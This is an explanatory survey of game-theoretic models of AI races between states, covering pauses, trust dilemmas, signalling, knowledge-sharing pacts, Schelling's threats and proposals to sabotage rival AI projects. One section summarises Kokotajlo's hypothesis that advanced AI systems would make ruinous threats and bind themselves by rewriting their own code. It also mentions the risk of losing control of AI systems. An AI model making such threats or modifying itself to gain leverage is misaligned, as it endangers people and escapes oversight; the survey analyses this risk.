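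In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They chose this figure by judgement rather than measurement, after reviewing surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Pausing removes the danger entirely, and a state that pauses can still win, even against one that races. If both pause, one of them still wins. The model therefore compares hasty development with perfectly safe development, which is a more attractive alternative than giving the technology up.

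Four outcomes are possible: both states race whatever happens, both pause, each does best to match the other (as in the stag hunt), or the leader pauses and the laggard races. The formulas in the preprint's appendix give the following ranges of *C* when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). The last column is for a leader that would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused.

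| Outcome | Equal rivals | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Each matches the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A leader this far ahead has little reason to race. If the laggard pauses, racing raises the leader's chance of winning only from 88 to 97 per cent, and a leader that races and wins faces a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, so it takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to make the laggard hold back.

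The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. Between equal rivals, a mutual pause first becomes stable when *C* is 1.6. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers this threshold to 0.8, as does doubling the technological uncertainty. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the threshold would rise to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real races unfold over time, that two governments may have different beliefs about *C*, and that leaders facing elections may not pursue their country's long-term interest. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of 15 per cent and at the definition of pausing, though it is not an objection to the algebra.

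### Is the problem one of trust?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they reply, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

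In the paper's illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that the other will, so even deep distrust would not cause a race. But another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, they will build unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. The required trust rises from 11 to 90 per cent because racing alone is far worse than mutual restraint in the table, but only slightly worse in the second example.

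In Roussel and colleagues' model of a winner-takes-all race between equal rivals, trust decides the outcome if governments consider a catastrophe between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. Below that range they would race even if they trusted each other, and above it they would hold back even without trust. The range narrows as one state pulls ahead, and it vanishes once the leader's chance of winning if both pause exceeds about 79 per cent. Persuading the laggard that the leader will pause then does nothing by itself to prevent a race, because the leader's pause is part of what makes racing attractive to the laggard.

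A decisive military advantage raises *W*, which by itself makes a pause harder to sustain. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works only if the advantage raises the danger by more than it raises *W*. They argue that it does, because only very rapid progress could produce such a lead, and rapid progress would leave little time to develop methods of control. This is plausible, but a government that expects the technology to develop differently will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also include the risk that a rival attacks the project, which Roussel and colleagues leave out. That risk makes racing alone less attractive.

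The opposite conclusion follows if the rival is going to deploy anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) modelled a race already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy and a catastrophe harms both equally. Each side suffers the same harm whichever of them causes the catastrophe, so that harm does not affect its choice between deploying and waiting. A side may then deploy even though it expects the result to be worse than if nobody had. According to Tan, a larger catastrophe deters neither side and widens the range of conditions in which this happens. He proposes imposing a penalty that only the deployer bears, or giving the loser a share of the prize.

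The harm from a catastrophe affects a side's decision only if that side's restraint would reduce the total risk. Suppose winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. If holding back means giving up the prize but lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, it avoids an expected loss of 2 and gives up 1, so a side should hold back. If the rival would deploy just as soon and just as carelessly, holding back avoids no loss, however harmful the catastrophe. A pause always lowers the risk in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because the state that pauses may win and would then deploy safely, but not in Tan's, where the side that waits leaves the deployment to its rival. Tan therefore distinguishes his game from one by researchers at the RAND Corporation, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe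 exceeds the advantage of being first.

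## Theory: how distrust blocks restraint, and what makes reassurance believable

With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, a side holds back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, point out that both sides must think this. Suppose everybody knows that A is peaceful, but A thinks B is probably an aggressor that will deploy whatever happens. A deploys to protect itself. B may be peaceful too, but it knows what A thinks, so it expects A to deploy and deploys too, even though it knows A is peaceful.

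In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978 as a stag hunt. When a state acquires weapons only for protection, its neighbour sees that they could also be used to attack and arms in turn. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, because a peaceful state then looks like an aggressor whenever it protects itself, and an aggressor can pass off its preparations as defence. Drell's example of the leaky shield showed that missile shields raise this problem.

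Jervis thought such spirals occur partly because governments do not understand them. If so, better understanding would be a remedy. Later work suggests that governments can reason correctly and still end up in a spiral.

### How a small doubt spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two sides that each know their own cost of deploying but not the other's. Suppose, for example, that each side's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A side that deploys alone gains 0.4 minus its cost, and a side that holds back while the other deploys loses 10. A side whose cost is below 0.4 will deploy whatever the other does, but the chance that a given side's cost is that low is only 5 per cent.

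A side with a cost of 0.8 would prefer mutual restraint, but it faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.5. Deploying avoids that loss and adds an expected gain of 0.38, so it is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.88. This raises the chance that a side will deploy to 11 per cent. Each side can work this out, and an 11 per cent risk makes deployment worthwhile at any cost up to about 1.46, which raises the chance to 18 per cent. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both sides deploy, although there was a 90 per cent chance that both would have preferred mutual restraint. Each side works through all these steps in its reasoning before it chooses.

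The doubt spreads this far only if there are enough moderately wary sides to pass it on. For every possible cost, the chance that a side's cost is lower than that must be at least the cost divided by the loss from holding back alone. If 5 per cent of sides would always deploy and all the others had costs between 6 and 8, even the wariest of the others would need to see a 58 per cent risk before deploying, so mutual restraint could survive among them. A small doubt also spreads only if it exists on both sides. If everybody knew A's cost, and it was not very low, A could hold back despite the 5 per cent risk, and B would have no reason to fear A. In the earlier case of the peaceful A, doubt on one side was enough because it was large.

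### What cheap talk can change

Without a court to enforce it, an arms treaty is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. It is hard to see how such talk could help, because each side wants the other to hold back regardless of its own plans, and so has a reason to sound peaceful either way.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found a way for talk to carry information. Sides with the lowest and the highest costs of deploying both speak softly, while those with fairly low costs speak harshly. If both sides speak softly, those with the highest costs hold back and those with the lowest deploy. If both speak harshly, both hold back, because each has shown that it isn't a lowest-cost side, which would always deploy. If one speaks softly and the other harshly, both deploy.

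No side gains by changing its tone. The most aggressive sides speak softly to lull their rivals, and the most peaceful do so because harsh words would get them into more arms races. Those in between care most about matching the other side's choice, and they speak harshly because that lets them predict exactly what the other will do.

With the numbers above, their equations imply that talk raises the chance of mutual restraint from zero to 44 per cent. The chance is 73 per cent if only one side in 200 would always deploy, and 90 per cent if only one in 2,000 would. But talk works only if both sides interpret it this way, and another equilibrium always exists in which they ignore it. A peaceful side that trusts conciliatory messages will also sometimes meet an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who in 1935 signed a treaty limiting his fleet that he did not intend to keep. In a prisoner's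 dilemma, talk achieves nothing, because each side already knows that the other will deploy.

### When one side misreads the other

So far each side has been unsure of the other's aims. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this uncertainty "mistrust" and distinguish it from misperception and misunderstanding. Misperception is misreading what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or how far it now trusts you. For example, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

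In their model, two sides meet repeatedly and take turns to move first. Suppose both are peaceful and have the stag-hunt payoffs, but each sees a 20 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor, and restraint looks like deployment 5 per cent of the time. In the first round A holds back, but B thinks that A has deployed. An aggressor always deploys, whereas a peaceful A would rarely appear to, so B raises its estimate that A is an aggressor from 20 to 83 per cent. B therefore deploys when its turn comes to move first.

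A doesn't know about the mistake, so it can't tell whether B is an aggressor, B has misread A, or A has just misread B. A's estimate of the probability that B is an aggressor rises to 72 per cent. With these payoffs, a side that moves first holds back only if its estimate is below 65 per cent, so A deploys too, and neither ever holds back again. If A could see that B had misread it, A would keep holding back until B read it correctly, and the two would eventually reach a lasting peace.

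Making such mistakes much rarer reduces deployment only modestly. If each side remembers only the rival's last opening move and the misreading rate is 5 per cent, the two make a fresh start every third round, because an apparently hostile act is weak evidence of who began the quarrel. If the rate falls to 1 per cent, a hostile act becomes stronger evidence of aggression, and fresh starts come only every fourteenth round. As a result, the share of rounds with any deployment falls only from about 10 to 7 per cent. A government may therefore gain more by telling its rival what it believes it saw than by improving its surveillance.

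These results assume that each side cares only about the current round. A side that also cares about the future might take a risk now to show that it is peaceful.

### Signals that an aggressor will not copy

A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because an aggressive party would lose too much by copying it. A state might cut its forces, pass up an easy conquest or buy weapons useful mainly for defence. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

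Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model with simple payoffs. Two sides play two rounds, and the first-round stakes are a fraction or multiple of the second-round stakes. A peaceful side has stag-hunt payoffs, getting 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from deploying alone. For an aggressive side, these two payoffs are swapped. Both types of side lose equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but only an aggressive side gives up a gain by holding back when its rival does too.

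The payoffs imply limits on the size of a useful signal. The table gives first-round stakes as a percentage of second-round stakes.

| Chance each side gives the other of being peaceful | An aggressor may copy the signal if stakes are below | A peaceful side will not risk it if stakes are above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 400% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |

Suppose each side gives the other a 20 per cent chance of being peaceful. If the first-round stakes are 30 per cent of the later ones, an aggressor may hold back at first and deploy when more is at stake. If they are 80 per cent, even a peaceful side will not risk holding back. If they are 50 per cent, peaceful sides hold back and aggressors deploy, so each side learns whether the other is peaceful.

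Kydd argued in 2005 that peaceful states can find suitable signals however little they trust each other. The table supports him, since the range of useful signals never disappears, but the range is only about one percentage point wide when the chance is 5 per cent. A government would have to choose a signal within that range without knowing exactly how much its rival trusted it. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, players with peaceful payoffs cooperated less often than the model predicted.

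### Reassurance from a side about to become much stronger

Kydd's aggressor reveals itself because it will not give up an early gain, but an aggressor that expects to become overwhelmingly strong can give up that gain and wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for the United States and powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks. A rival might fear that such systems would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, an ability to get its way indefinitely, and might attack to prevent this. Patell and Guest are not sure such an advantage is possible, but the fear of it could cause a war anyway. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

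Two difficulties affect every answer. The first, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain today's America may be trivial to a much stronger one. The second, called the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change, because new leaders take over or because power makes the old ones more ambitious.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that a government could accept to make its promise believable.

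| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit held by a third party |

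Sunk and instalment costs fail to reassure the rival in their model. Suppose that a rival's attack would cost America 10 and that an aggressive American government would gain 50 by using its advantage. That government would pay a sunk cost of 20 to prevent the attack, because it would still gain 30 overall. Only a cost above 60 would deter it. A peaceful government would not pay that much, because it has only the loss of 10 to avoid. Here the aggressive side has more to gain from appearing peaceful, which is the reverse of Kydd's model.

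Tying hands, or making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, works if the penalty is at least 50. Both kinds of government would then make the promise, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced, but neither kind would have a reason to use the advantage. The two kinds would behave differently only if the aggressive government feared leaving its advantage unused more than it feared a war now.

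Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be such a large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a dominant United States. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. For example, America could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its word. But a deposit that is large today might be small relative to an economy transformed by AI, and a strong enough America might take it back by force.

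Because of the type shift problem, a restrained government must also be unlikely to turn aggressive later. In the model, the rival attacks if the chance of that change exceeds its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 10 and 100, the rival attacks when the chance is above 10 per cent. This assumes that a government that turned aggressive would use its advantage. It would not do so if the penalty outweighed the gain, so a change of government matters only if the new leaders give more weight to the advantage than to the penalty.

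A more drastic approach is to remove the option to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities or that refused to use them against other countries. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and the rival would have to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless system might contribute to research that led to a new weapon or help build a successor without the same limits. The owner of a weapon designed to fire only in response to an attack could try to trigger it by faking one. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be harder to manipulate, because it only has to detect its own location.

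Patell and Guest also suggest less ambitious measures. The government could continue regular diplomacy, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. They consider each measure weak alone but think several together might help. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

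Whether these measures would be enough depends on what the rival already believes. If the rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and would use it, Patell and Guest think a credible promise is very difficult and may require technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that America would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that America would use it. The combined risk is 12 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which the rival would attack in the example above. Modest measures that reduced the last estimate to 45 per cent would lower the combined risk to 9 per cent. Reassurance may also be needed only until the rival catches up. But progress in AI could raise the other two estimates, and the original measures would then no longer be enough.

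### Why inspection may not be acceptable

A rival that cannot rely on a promise may ask for inspections, but these raise the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman described. If one side needs to know more than the other can safely show, they cannot make an agreement, even if both want one and intend to keep it.

If a country protects its missile launchers by hiding them, inspectors who count every launcher will also learn where each one is. The country can safely show the launchers if they could survive an attack even when their locations are known. For AI, Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the United States. An attacker could use the same information to choose which data centres to hit, and a close examination of the AI systems could reveal how to build better ones.

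Distrust makes this conflict worse, because a suspicious side demands more thorough inspection while a side that fears attack allows less. Costly signals can therefore help even if they are too weak to replace inspection, since they may reduce how much each side needs to see.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Making cheating less attractive also reduces the need for inspection. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact between the leader and the laggard in a technology race. The laggard agrees to do no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both race from then on.

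Both sides can benefit from this arrangement. The leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one side is testing new technology. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could still rejoin the race. If the leader paid money instead, it might eventually stop, because it would have less to fear from a race as it moved further ahead. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point, so the leader may never offer the deal.

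Whether the pact holds can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, a side that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. The harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. The pact then works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries and accept a race that it will probably win.

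Lower stakes do not necessarily make agreement easier. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the laggard in this example would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, a laggard that is far behind gives up without being offered anything, while if they are very valuable, no pact is possible at any gap. Stafford and Trager leave open how governments would measure the gap, which is a serious practical problem if an error of one discovery can prevent agreement.

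The pact can survive without full inspection. In one version that Stafford and Trager examined, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still comply if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on fixed dates. This can also work, but the pact may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating. Only one side can cheat unseen in each version, so neither shows that a pact would survive if both could.

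Stafford and Trager see the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed only a ban on spreading the weapons. Other countries objected, and the final text included articles on sharing peaceful technology. According to one historical account they discuss, this was not a bargain, because Washington was not committed to providing help when it ratified the treaty.

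The treaty's record also raises a doubt about the pact. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Shared knowledge holds the leader to its promise because the laggard can rejoin the race, but it also leaves the laggard closer to the dangerous technology if the pact fails.

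## Theory: threats to destroy a passage or a fleet

A government that cannot rely on its rival's promises may instead threaten to destroy something unless the rival holds back, withdraws or gives something up. The threat's credibility depends largely on who would suffer from the destruction.

### Three things a side can threaten to destroy

| Threat to destroy | What the target would lose | What the threatener would lose | When carrying it out is rational |
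|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's force | The force | The cost of the attack and of any retaliation | When the danger removed is greater than that cost |
| A passage both need | Use of the passage | Use of the passage | Rarely, since it hurts the threatener as much as the target |
| The threatener's own asset | The chance to take the asset | The asset | When the rival will probably take the asset and use it to do harm |

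Suppose a state would lose 8 if a rival used a fleet against it, and 3 if it destroyed the fleet first. An attack is then worthwhile if the rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to use the fleet, even if nobody has made a demand. Britain attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807 and the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in 1940 to remove a danger of this kind.

The rival has good reason to believe such a threat but may have little reason to comply. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it includes an implicit promise not to destroy anything if the other side complies. This assurance is worthless if the fleet is just as dangerous after the rival complies, because the threatener still gains by destroying it. Meeting the demand must therefore reduce the danger. If the rival disarmed enough ships to cut the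 expected damage from 4 to 2, the threatener would no longer gain by spending 3 on an attack. A pledge not to use the fleet would have the same effect only if the threatener believed it.

With a passage such as the Panama Canal, the threat is harder to believe than the assurance. A side that needs the passage does not want to destroy it, so the rival can easily believe that the passage will be spared if it complies. For the same reason, the rival will doubt that the threatening side would destroy the passage after a refusal. That side might do so if the rival was about to deny it access anyway, or if a reputation for carrying out threats would be worth more in later disputes than the passage.

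A side may also threaten to destroy its own ships or factories so that the rival cannot take them. Suppose an asset is worth 10 to its owner, and the rival would use it to do a further 6 in harm. The owner loses 10 by destroying the asset and 16 if the rival captures it, so destroying it is rational if the chance of capture is above 62.5 per cent. When the chance is well below that, the threat is a bluff, but an owner that waits too long may lose the asset before it can act. The threat also pressures only a rival that wants the asset intact. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling mentions hearing of patients in mental institutions who sometimes got their way by threatening to injure themselves, presumably because the attendants wanted them unharmed.

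### A risk that neither side controls

Suppose a canal is worth 10 to each of two sides, and A threatens to destroy it unless B makes a concession that would transfer 4 from B to A. If B were sure that A would destroy the canal after a refusal, it would give up 4 to save 10. But once B has refused, A would lose 10 and gain nothing by destroying the canal. B therefore expects A to leave the canal intact, and refuses.

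A threat that creates only a risk of destruction can work better than a threat of certain destruction. If refusing creates a risk *r*, B's expected loss from refusing is 10*r*, which is more than the concession when *r* is above 40 per cent. A may be able to create this risk without having to choose destruction. For example, it could send troops to the canal, where a clash might escalate. Schelling called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance".

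The outcome has to be partly outside A's control. If A merely promised to roll a die and destroy the canal on certain numbers, it would still lose 10 by keeping its word when one of those numbers came up, so B would expect it to back out. In Schelling's main example, the United States might not choose a nuclear war over a minor act of Soviet aggression. But a crisis puts forces on alert, and a false alarm or a misread move could then start a war that nobody chose. Soviet leaders only had to doubt that the two governments could keep events under control, even if they did not believe that Washington would decide to destroy both countries.

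A has to consider that B may refuse even when refusing looks foolish. A may have misjudged what B values, A's message may not have reached B, or B may already have committed itself to refusing. The table applies Schelling's method to the canal, assuming that A has somehow committed itself so that a refusal leads to destruction either 40 per cent of the time (strictly, slightly more) or always.

| Chance that B refuses anyway | A's expected gain from threatening a 40% risk | A's expected gain from threatening certain destruction |
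|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | −3.0 |

If B has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, A gains on average by threatening a 40 per cent risk of destroying the canal, but loses on average by threatening certain destruction. Even with the smaller threat, there is a 12 per cent chance that both sides lose the canal.

The danger may also begin before B can respond. Schelling imagined a driver whose passenger pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the passenger throws the gun out the window. The passenger has no reason to believe the threat until the car is going dangerously fast, so the driver must risk a crash before the passenger can comply. If A's troops had a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the canal before B could respond, A's expected gain would fall from 4 to 2.6, even if B was certain to give in.

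Few governments would accept a 40 per cent risk of disaster all at once, but they might drift into one. If a confrontation at the canal carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each day, the total risk reaches 40 per cent after ten days. Yet B's expected loss from waiting one more day is only 0.5, much less than it would lose by conceding. A faces the same expected loss, so B may hold out in the hope that A will give up first. The outcome then depends on which side will tolerate the danger for longer, and A has no obvious advantage. As Schelling remarked, surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game safe, and B likewise learns little about the danger from a crisis that ends peacefully.

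Threats that leave something to chance therefore suit small demands better than large ones. A concession worth 0.5 would require a risk of only 5 per cent. Schelling also suggested dividing a threat into small parts. A could close the canal for one day, reducing each side's payoff by perhaps 0.1, and say that it will do so again each time B refuses. B can believe this because A loses little from each closure, and each closure makes the next one more credible. The method does not work if A can only destroy the canal all at once.

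### Why a believed threat can still fail

Suppose A credibly threatens to destroy B's fleet, which is worth 10 to B, unless B makes a concession that B values at 4. B is left with nothing if it refuses, and with 6 if it complies and A keeps its word. But B sees some chance, *s*, that A will destroy the fleet even if B complies. Complying is then worth 6 − 10*s* on average, so B refuses if *s* is above 60 per cent.

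B may also be able to use the fleet before A can destroy it. If striking at once would be worth 3 to B, it will comply only if *s* is below 30 per cent. A more powerful threat can make this problem worse. If A's ships could destroy the whole fleet in an hour, B would have no doubt about the consequences of refusing, but it would also be defenceless if it complied and A broke its word. Schelling warned that too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead the target to strike first.

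Each side may then attack only because it fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether this fear could lead two rational players to attack even if both understood their predicament. A small doubt spreads in a similar way in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

Setting a deadline is also harder when the threatened force can move or hide. If A gives B a week to answer, B can use the week to send its ships out of reach. If A gives B an hour, B's government may not have time to reach a decision or get orders to its captains. A's chance of success also falls while it waits, so A has a reason to attack before its own deadline. B can work this out, so A's assurance is harder to believe.

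A target that sees a threat coming has other defences. Schelling's list includes completing the forbidden act before the threat arrives, visibly committing to the act, and cutting off communication so that the threat can't be delivered. The target must do these things before the threatener commits itself. If B cuts its telephone lines after A has committed, A is still bound by its threat and B loses its chance to comply.

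### When both sides bind themselves

In earlier sections, restraint failed because nobody could make promises binding. The ability to make binding promises can also cause disasters, if both sides commit to incompatible demands.

Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer final. In a negotiation over a house, whoever says it first wins, because the other can only accept the price or give up the deal. But if the two bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. If the buyer has committed to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, they have no deal, even if both would have preferred $17,500. Schelling thought that people who saw this danger would be less willing to commit.

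Whether the risk of a fight deters two sides from committing themselves depends on the stakes. Suppose they are dividing a prize of 10. If neither commits, each gets 5. If only one does, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both do, they fight and get nothing. This is a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Let *k* be the chance that the other side will commit without knowing what this side has done. On average, committing is worth 8(1 − *k*) and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, so committing is better if *k* is below 60 per cent. If each side thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of committing, both commit and get nothing.

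*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such a system would threaten others whenever it expected them to give in, and would give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. Each system would therefore want to commit before it learned of the other's commitment, and so before it had thought very carefully. Who is first in this race depends on what each system knows when it commits, and not necessarily on when it commits.

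In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of land, and the first system has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first 33 and the second 67, because the second could have used twice as much. The first insists on 50, the second on 67, and they go to war because each considers the other a bully.

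One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this outcome and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early might make them act before they were wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, who usually have a reputation to protect. He answered that an AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its own code, and might not expect to meet others who would punish it later. His reply is weaker if the systems must deal with each other repeatedly, or can't prove to each other what their code will do. He was unsure whether the problem was a big one.

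One proposed remedy is a conditional commitment, such as a promise to accept an equal split if the other side has made the same promise. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, suggests studying program equilibrium, in which each side delegates its choice to a computer program that can respond to the other's program. Neither side then needs to commit blindly, but each must verify the other's program. The two sides must also agree on what counts as an equal split, which the systems in Kokotajlo's example did not. How a conditional commitment should treat a rival that has already committed unconditionally is also unclear, because giving in would reward the rival for racing to commit, while refusing could lead to a fight.

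The two sides could instead agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. The Foundation's agenda describes two countries that both trust a computer simulation of war and give a disputed territory to whichever country wins the simulation. They avoid fighting, but the simulation, like Powell's coin toss, cannot force the loser to accept the result.

According to the agenda, greater openness may let a country detect a rival's dangerous commitment while the rival is still preparing it. But openness can also encourage commitments. In a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Societies may do better to restrict which commitments people can make. The law does not usually let people make a threat more credible by arranging to go to prison if they fail to carry it out, according to the agenda.

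If two sides have publicly made incompatible commitments, both have an interest in undoing them, but each wants the other to give way. Schelling advised helping the opponent find an interpretation of its pledge that allows it to concede. This is easier with a vague public pledge than with an automatic device or a computer program.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use threats of sabotage to stop one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would give it lasting power over the others, its rivals would disable the project. The rivals would also act if they thought the state might lose control of its system, since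 that would endanger them too.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is a threat to destroy a force before it exists, so carrying it out can be rational if the coming power shift is large enough compared with the damage from a fight. Hendrycks and colleagues consider deterrence by such threats the default, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so deterrence depends on whether states can recognise a dangerous project and are able and willing to stop it.

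A developer needs to know which activities would provoke an attack, and its rivals need to see when it has begun them. Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts rather than intentions, but progress towards dominance may involve no single visible act. The same kind of data centre can train a dangerous system or serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate from spying to covert sabotage to open attack, and to let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections and report only whether a site complies, though they call this speculative.

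Without reliable inspection, a state has only weak assurance that holding back will protect it from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. Suppose three rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 27 per cent. A state has less reason to hold back if it expects to be attacked anyway.

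The chance of stopping a project also has to be high to deter a developer if the prize is large. In the first table, deploying alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If successful sabotage would leave the developer with 1, the developer does better to hold back when sabotage has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If the developer values deploying alone at 21 instead of 5, the chance must be above 90 per cent.

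A developer might put its project underground to protect it, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that construction could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers would remain a threat. Rivals could also act during construction or threaten something else the state values. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommend an agreement not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Such an agreement would need inspections, since a state that secretly broke it might gain a protected project and a chance to get ahead.

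Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep powerful systems away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to observe progress and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend protection against terrorists and disloyal staff, and consider protection against the most capable states implausible. Barnett and Scher think that rivals can probably see and disrupt projects today, when training the most advanced systems requires many thousands of specialised chips, but that developers could hide a project more easily if they came to need far fewer. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because its designs and staff would survive.

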